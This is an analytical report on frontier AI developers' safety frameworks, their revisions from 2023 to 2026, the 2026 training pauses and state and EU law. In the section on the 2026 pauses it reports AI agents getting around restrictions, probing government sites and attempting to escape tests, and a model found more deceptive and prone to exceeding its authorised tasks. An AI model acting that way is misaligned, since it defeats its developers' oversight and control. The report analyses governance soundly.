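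Formally, each new device must be as safe and effective as an older one. But if "equivalent" leaves room for a device to be 5 percent worse, a chain of ten such devices can end up 40 percent worse, just as Alder, Birch and Cedar did. The manufacturer also chooses which older device to use for the comparison. For one metal-on-metal hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, the chain of comparisons included 95 earlier devices and went back more than five decades. Some were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. The next year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that the procedure did not establish whether devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it.

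Most devices that reach the market this way do not fail like the ASR. The comparison sets only a minimum, and many devices are better than their predecessors because doctors and patients want good ones and injured patients can sue. The process is also more demanding than any AI developer faces under a voluntary framework, because an outside agency decides whether two products are equivalent. But a faulty hip mostly harms the people who have it, and doctors can count the failures and warn others. An AI catastrophe could harm people who had never used the model, and the first failure might be the worst. New hips also do much the same job as old ones, whereas a new AI model can have capabilities its predecessor lacked, which could make it far more dangerous even if it is equally well protected.

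### How frameworks changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish dated lists of their framework versions. The table combines these with the main changes at other developers. A change is "mixed" if it strengthened some commitments and weakened others.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first framework, with a promise to pause | New |
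| December 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes a framework that rules out releasing models above "medium" risk | New |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its first framework | New |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Takes on the burden of proof, but tests less often and widens its exception for reckless rivals | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommends security levels, but warns that adopting safeguards may depend on others | Mixed |
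| February 2025 | Seven developers, including Meta | Publish their first frameworks | New |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds an adjustment clause and new risk categories, and stops tracking persuasion | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Drops protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Looser |
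| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its implied promise to pause and introduces Risk Reports | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Meta | Has a new framework in use that covers loss of control | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds earlier thresholds and stronger security | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its trust request outside reviews | Tighter |
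| June 2026 | xAI | Replaces a numerical limit on dishonesty with a judgement | Looser |

Developers mostly added commitments until early 2025 and have since both tightened and loosened them, so the changes are not a steady decline. But the loosening is more important. Several of the tighter entries concern procedures or earlier warnings, while the looser parts of the mixed ones often concern what a company must do when a model is dangerous. Zhu found that three quarters of material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, which also suggests that the wording has become less demanding overall.

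Some changes are hard to classify. OpenAI said its April 2025 update brought "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. Fortune (2025) emphasised that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, when it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The old limit applied to risk after safeguards, however, so this change was smaller than it sounds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI had also stopped specifically testing models' powers of persuasion, where recent models had already reached medium risk. Dropping a risk category as models approach its limit invites suspicion, although OpenAI may have had good reasons to focus on other dangers.

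Meta's entry is mixed for a different reason. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had tested its Muse Spark model under an updated framework. But by July, Meta had weakened or voided its pledge to pause.

### Copying, shared pressure or learning?

If developers were copying each other, a change at one company would soon lead to similar changes at others. If they were responding to a shared pressure, several would change their standards at about the same time, after the same outside event. If they were learning, each would change its standards after its own experience, and should find that some safeguards were too weak and others unnecessary.

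Much of the frameworks' form comes from copying. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and observe that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's policy. Exceptions that apply when rivals are careless may have spread the same way. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all adopted broad ones in the 19 months after METR suggested them. But the three companies faced the same competitors, so each could have arrived at the idea independently of the others.

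Shared pressure is a better explanation for the timing. The Seoul commitments account for the cluster of first frameworks in February 2025, and Meta said its framework was in line with them. Legislation had a similar effect in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a second framework to meet new legal requirements, but Google DeepMind did not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff.

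Some revisions also clearly reflect learning. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, having used the extra time to improve them. It had also left some basic techniques out of its tests, and could not confidently predict how much more capable a model would be after a sixfold increase in effective compute. It responded by doubling the maximum interval between tests to six months, which it said would prevent rushed work. This seems a reasonable response to a three-day delay, though adding a week would have fixed the same problem.

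A company usually learns that a commitment is too burdensome before it learns that the commitment is too weak, because it feels the burden of a safeguard every day but may not notice that the safeguard doesn't work until someone gets past it. A company can therefore lower its standards because of what it has honestly learned, and to outsiders this looks much like giving in to competition.

Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 offers the best test of whether companies copy each other, since Williams and Freund predicted at the time that others might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing. Less than eight weeks later, Google DeepMind had instead strengthened its commitments. It added lower "tracked" thresholds to its framework, which call for proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet severe. It also raised its security standard for misuse,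 which had been RAND's level 2, meant to stop small groups of professional hackers. The new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These measures include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risk and round-the-clock incident response.

The same commentary criticises the new framework for leaving unclear who can block a release and when outsiders will be involved. It also notes that Google DeepMind did not adopt anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Those reports were supposed to make up for Anthropic's retreat, which Google DeepMind did not copy either. The two companies moved in opposite directions on protection against insiders, which Anthropic had narrowed the previous May.

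Meta and xAI fit the prediction better, since both had weakened commitments by the summer. But Meta's new framework was in use only six weeks after Anthropic's. Meta could have removed a pledge in that time, but it had probably been working on the framework for longer, given that Karnofsky needed a year to get Anthropic's rewrite through. Neither company appears to have cited Anthropic as a reason. With so few developers and so little time since February, the record can't rule out imitation, but it shows that imitation is far from automatic.

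### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a company can lead its rivals to raise their safety standards, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, that good practices attract talented people and so put pressure on rivals to match them, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

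As an example of the second mechanism, he describes asking candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but believes the upward pressure is strong and that people underestimate it because it works quietly.

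Karnofsky makes a more modest claim. He once expected companies to compete over the wording of their policies, with better wording leading to better behaviour. He now thinks that companies adopt policies, committed employees at some of them do good work in the spirit of those policies, and other companies then feel pressure to match whatever they can see. He also believes governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than ones nobody has tried. If he is right, voluntary imitation can lead to a legal minimum, which would work like the increases-only rule.

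Safety frameworks are the clearest success. They spread from one company to twelve and then into law. Giving outside evaluators employee-like access may be another success, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within about a month. OpenAI was probably not just imitating Anthropic, since Amodei notes that the White House accord advocated similar steps.

Protections against biological misuse also spread quickly. OpenAI outlined its extra safeguards a month after Anthropic applied ASL-3. But OpenAI's framework already required them at the threshold its models were approaching, so it would probably have added them anyway. When two developers' models become dangerous at about the same time, one will seem to be following the other even if each is acting independently.

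As with the practices Amodei describes to job candidates, outsiders can see that these safeguards exist, and a company can adopt them without falling behind its rivals. A promise to pause is visible but potentially very expensive, and security against foreign governments is both expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Neither has spread in the same way, and Anthropic has retreated from both. Competition may therefore raise cheap, visible safeguards while it lowers expensive or hidden ones, and an index that averages them could show no change.

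Written promises and safeguards can also move in different directions. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it weakened its commitments about future ones, and it has improved some since. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and, almost three months early, met its goal of matching or beating the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. The company also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public in November, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), although its policy no longer implied that it would.

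Amodei concedes that staying in the lead, which gives a company more influence over others, also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks the "top" Anthropic has in mind is still woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei believes a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

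Mowshowitz worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without having cared much about it, giving rival companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A more serious problem with the recruiting story is that Amodei is its only source, and he names none of the practices that spread this way.

His objection that the top may be too low applies to every relative standard. In the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the best possible outcome of matching was 0.90, because the strongest developer started there. If the public needed 0.95 to be safe, matching would not get there unless some developer had a reason to go higher first.

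## What developers did in 2026 when restraint was costly

Rivals can match a higher standard only if some developer adopts one first, and many people in the industry doubt that any company will do so if it would seriously hurt the company. Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July accepted that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Yet between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or a release at least five times. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents got around their restrictions during training or testing and took unauthorised actions.

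### Three pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced a pause first, stopping reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan dates OpenAI's pause to August, while Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. Anthropic apparently revealed its pause only after it had ended, so it could hardly have encouraged a rival to pause at the same time.

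Both companies also spent staff time on the problem. OpenAI built monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and stop the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work who would otherwise have been building things to sell.

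In late September OpenAI paused again. This time it stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI gave no date for resuming. It said it would restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made after the first incident had proved insufficient. OpenAI had therefore restarted before fixing the problem, which could be a sign of commercial pressure or just of how hard the problem is.

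Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI had presumably already paid for most of the training, so it gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the gap was short.

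### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's decision in November is the best evidence against the claim that no developer will hold back alone. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

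EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies only to that model's pretraining, not to Anthropic's other research. Outsiders also have to take the company's word for when pretraining would otherwise have started, although evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to check.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Alder were two months ahead of Birch, delaying all its work by six weeks would shrink its lead by about two thirds. Delaying only one stage may shrink it less, because Alder's researchers can use the time to improve their training methods.

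Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Suppose Alder's new model lets its researchers work 10 percent faster than the old one. Waiting two weeks would then set Alder's research back by a little over a day. If the new model doubled the researchers' speed, the wait would set the research back by a full week.

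The wait would matter more if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. If each new model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, Alder could get through at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. Developers currently take months to build each generation, so this limit is far from affecting them. Amodei described the wait as experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. He hoped to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, which suggests that for now the company could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

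### Did rivals follow, or gain?

All five decisions were unilateral in the sense that none depended on a rival's agreement. The table gives answers to three further questions.

| Decision | Did a rival follow? | Did a rival gain? | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer) | Anthropic paused too, after incidents of its own | No clear sign | In part, under the framework's rule for Critical models |
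| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks (summer) | OpenAI paused again in September, after another incident of its own | No clear sign | No |
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use of its best models (September) | Not directly | Unknown | Arguably, under the same rule |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Not directly | Unknown | Possibly, but the reported reason was the company's own alignment standards |
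| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (November) | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | No |

But lawmakers, experts and their own employees were pressing both companies to slow down, and both had just had embarrassing incidents. In the assurance game between Alder and Birch, Alder does better by being careful once it thinks Birch is more likely than not to be careful too. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic each had good reason to think the other would probably be careful. Neither had the same reason to expect it of other developers. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading AI laboratory to reveal such a pause.

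There is little evidence that the pauses did lasting commercial damage. Ortutay of the Associated Press (AP) reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record. By then, investors had known about its summer pause for more than two months. But Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days after the listing, so the offering isn't evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

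Anthropic's research also kept speeding up. AP (2026), citing an analysis by METR, reported that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Four lost weeks are about 8 percent of a year, which is small next to a doubling. But each later pause gives up more progress, because a six-week delay at double speed loses as much as a twelve-week delay would have before.

These cases refute the claim that no developer will ever hold back unless its rivals do, but not the narrower claim that none will hold back long enough to lose its place. Every pause of known length lasted weeks, and no company is known to have stayed paused while a rival overtook it. The cases also come from two leading companies, over five months when both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look responsible. Outsiders are also much more likely to learn that a company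 stopped than that it had doubts and carried on.

The cases are also only limited evidence that written commitments work. A rule helped cause OpenAI's first pause, but Anthropic delayed its training even though it had dropped its implied promise to pause nine months earlier. But rivals can't plan around decisions that a company makes case by case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

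### Commitments, proposals and agreement

Company leaders also wrote a great deal about slowing down in 2026, but most of it is not binding. Amodei, Kaplan and Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and employees of Google DeepMind and Meta. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies within hours of its publication.

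Those endorsements did not commit either company to a delay. They are also compatible with Kaplan's argument in February that stopping alone would not help anyone, because the petition was about slowing down together. The petition depended on the US government, and according to Condon, the president told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The only firm commitment in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was the promise to admit outside evaluators. In his September 6 essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Pachocki and Altman expressed agreement, but neither promised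 to hold back a particular model.

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, combined proposals for legislation with steps Anthropic was already taking. The delay is the firmest part because it had already begun. Later that day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

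*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes two proposed principles for shared standards. First, developers should keep superintelligence from getting too far ahead of human intelligence, within limits that change over time. These limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. Second, developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. This resembles the rule already in OpenAI's framework, but would apply to every developer.

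In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He noted that OpenAI referred to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. A measure like that would at least give developers something to compare. But Downes has a point, because a limit that rises with the industry's confidence will not restrain a confident industry unless someone outside it judges whether that confidence is justified.

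In the essay's strongest sentence, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. They described this as a commitment every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. Like Amodei's statement about when Anthropic would stop, it sets a fixed standard. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given outsiders a test for judging when it must stop.

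### A threshold met in advance

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its newest model had not met that threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the documents and found that both statements could be true.

Anthropic can meet the threshold with either a model that can replace its researchers or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing them, but it may count a doubling that it only expects. It based its finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, published the day before, it assessed only that model and described its conclusion as uncertain.

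Anthropic has a good reason to count expectations, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already months old. In its first share prospectus, on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It announced the finding eight days after that.

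METR had already come close to the same conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which also saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

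Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's wider findings as a speedup of about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR also thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Because the plausible range extends well to either side of two, a company could honestly report being above or below the threshold, and what it reports may depend on the consequences of crossing. Karnofsky had warned that companies would be under pressure to deny crossing a threshold that might force a pause. By November 2026, crossing this threshold no longer forced a pause, and Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had a model that met it.

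The public can't check the forecast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not told investors which models it expects to double the pace, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although the company has said that further reports will follow.

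### Does Anthropic have to delay now?

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. Its definition of that term uses the same two tests as the threshold, so a finding that the company has met the threshold seems to satisfy this first condition. The condition could be met even if no single existing model fits the definition, because the leader's promise also covers models that Anthropic will imminently have, and the company based its finding on models it expects.

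The promises also depend on how close rivals are. As the leader, Anthropic would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model. That is difficult to show, because Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But Anthropic believes it has information that would speed up its rivals, and Amodei refers to a "commercial lead" that the company has sometimes partly given up. Anthropic may well be ahead, but the policy does not define how far ahead it must be.

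If Anthropic is not clearly ahead, its promise to match careful competitors could apply, but only if every competitor with highly capable models is careful enough. OpenAI would probably have such models. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that OpenAI is careful enough, because OpenAI stopped training in September over its own inadequate safeguards.

Most likely, then, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic is in the position of Alder when Birch is close behind and can't show that its models are safe. It must still carry out its own plans for security, monitoring and alignment assessment, and it has said it will "strongly consider pausing" where the promises do not apply. The pretraining delay is consistent with that statement, but when Amodei explained the delay, he mentioned a new internal standard and not the promises. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating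 the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Anthropic's old policy might have been stricter. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security at a similar threshold, and Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic calls its assessment of Mythos 5.2 "uncertain", so it might have struggled to show this. It would then have had to bring in stronger security, or other measures giving the same assurance, however long that took. Instead, it has chosen a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights.

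### The condemnation of Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter against the company. The signatories said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building AI faster.

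The institute cited Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes more than 90 percent of its own code, and METR's finding that development had nearly doubled in speed. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, argued that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. He wanted a fixed standard first and a common one afterwards, whereas Amodei wants most of the restraint to come from everyone acting together.

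The charge of racing is well supported, since Anthropic itself expects its use of AI to double the pace of progress. The company announced February's rewrite and Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" describes it poorly. The word fits the November threshold finding better.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter directly. Twelve days later, Amodei wrote that his "race to the top" did not mean rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI, and that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes force its decisions.

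The signatories wrote before Anthropic announced its delay, but the delay only partly addresses their complaint, because Anthropic can still use its existing models to speed up research while it waits to train the next one. The 14-day wait for each new model, though short, addresses the complaint more directly.

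## How law treats fixed and relative standards

No law appears to have forced the pauses and delays of 2026. A law could force a pause or delay by setting a level of safety, by requiring a procedure, or by holding a developer to its own published framework. The three American states that regulate frontier developers require procedures and hold developers to their own frameworks. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to setting a level of safety, but lets each developer define that level.

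| Law | In force | Does it set a level of safety? | What a large developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | No | Publish a framework and comply with it | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | No | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) | No | The same as in California, with a yearly audit | Attorney general and private auditors |
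| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Published July 10, 2025; the AI Act's underlying duties began that August | "Acceptable" risk, by the developer's own criteria | Go ahead only if risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office |

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. But the law doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be. Alder, the hypothetical developer, would comply if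 it published a weak framework and followed it. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

California and New York had both considered setting something closer to a level of safety. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. Governor Hochul, who objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", signed it that December only after she and the legislature agreed on changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the ban with California's approach.

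New York's amended act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats the operative words of California's law. It requires a little more detail and lets a new office in the state's financial services department write further rules, including reporting requirements. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

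Illinois added the strongest check with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to MS Law Group, the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The audits start only in 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents as time to build the necessary expertise. A company that made undemanding commitments and kept them all could still receive a perfect report.

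Other developers' practices play only a small part in these laws. California and New York require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, but don't require them to match those practices. California encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", and Illinois uses the same words, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

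California and New York also partly exclude rivals' models from the baseline. Their definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the risk from a model providing dangerous information that is already publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". Alder can therefore disregard information its model provides if anyone could find it in a textbook, but not if the only other source is Birch's chatbot. Anthropic's 2023 policy made the same distinction. Alder might still argue that if attackers could easily use Birch's model instead, its own would not "materially contribute" to a disaster, as the definition requires.

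### Does an adjustment clause make lower safeguards lawful?

Suppose Alder's SB 53 framework promises to stop 99 percent of attempts to get weapons help and copies OpenAI's adjustment clause word for word. Birch then releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, and Alder weakens its own so that they stop only 95 percent.

Alder has probably not broken the law if it met the clause's conditions, because SB 53 requires it to comply with its framework and the clause is part of that framework. If it skipped a condition, for example by not announcing the change, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A court might then have to decide whether the change "meaningfully" increased the overall risk, which Alder would have decided for itself under a voluntary policy.

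Without the clause, Alder could get to 95 percent by rewriting its framework. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need any official's approval. If Alder used the clause instead, it could argue that it had not modified the framework and owed no justification. An adjustment clause could therefore reduce what the public learns, unless it requires an announcement, as OpenAI's does.

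In either case, Alder would have to summarise its risk assessments when it next released a new or substantially modified model. It also could not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it had followed its framework. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check whether Alder had met the clause's conditions. But several conditions depend on how good Birch's safeguards are, and the auditor would have access to Alder's records but not Birch's.

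### Legal documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI and Anthropic each comply with the law through a document separate from their better-known safety policy. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, which has no adjustment clause, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI could therefore lawfully use the adjustment clause in its Preparedness Framework only if it still complied with the Governance Framework.

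The two frameworks are still linked. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. California's attorney general could argue that these links make parts of the voluntary Preparedness Framework enforceable. OpenAI would presumably answer that it designated only the Governance Framework.

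Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". The voluntary policy contains Anthropic's promises to delay in certain circumstances and to match careful competitors. California could not penalise Anthropic merely for breaking these promises unless the compliance framework repeats them. The state could act if Anthropic made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely promised to delay and later changed its mind would therefore probably not be penalised.

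Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent developers from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly" as competition intensified. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It kept publishing reports and explained the change at length, so it did nothing that SB 53 was meant to prevent. Companies can still weaken their commitments under the law, though it makes doing so harder to hide.

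### The European code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that a developer can adopt to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

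The central rule is Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, a developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The rule has no exception for when rivals are careless, so it is a fixed standard in form.

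Each developer writes its own test of what is acceptable. For the main risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must include a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing and people may get around its safeguards. It must also justify its claim that these criteria keep the risks acceptable.

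Unlike a voluntary framework, the code gives a regulator something to examine, because the AI Office receives the developer's unredacted framework and a report on each model. The code doesn't expressly forbid Alder from writing that its risks are acceptable whenever Birch's are larger, but Alder would have to defend that criterion to officials who could reject it.

The code also contains relative standards. It defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of advanced models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. Evaluations must be at least state of the art. This standard rises when anyone finds a better method, and a careless developer can't lower it as it could lower an average.

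One exemption resembles an adjustment clause. A developer need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. If Birch publishes the weights of a more capable model than Alder's, Alder no longer has to protect its own weights under the code. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. But the exemption does not specify how to treat a model that is worse overall and better at something dangerous. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it covers only security, so Alder must keep its safeguards against misuse.

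### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies for a given risk, the developer can skip outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report, an exemption OpenAI has written into its Governance Framework.

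A developer can't easily use this provision to excuse itself by pointing to a rival's model. It may use another company's model as a reference only if it has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the weights. In practice, it will mostly compare new models with its own earlier ones.

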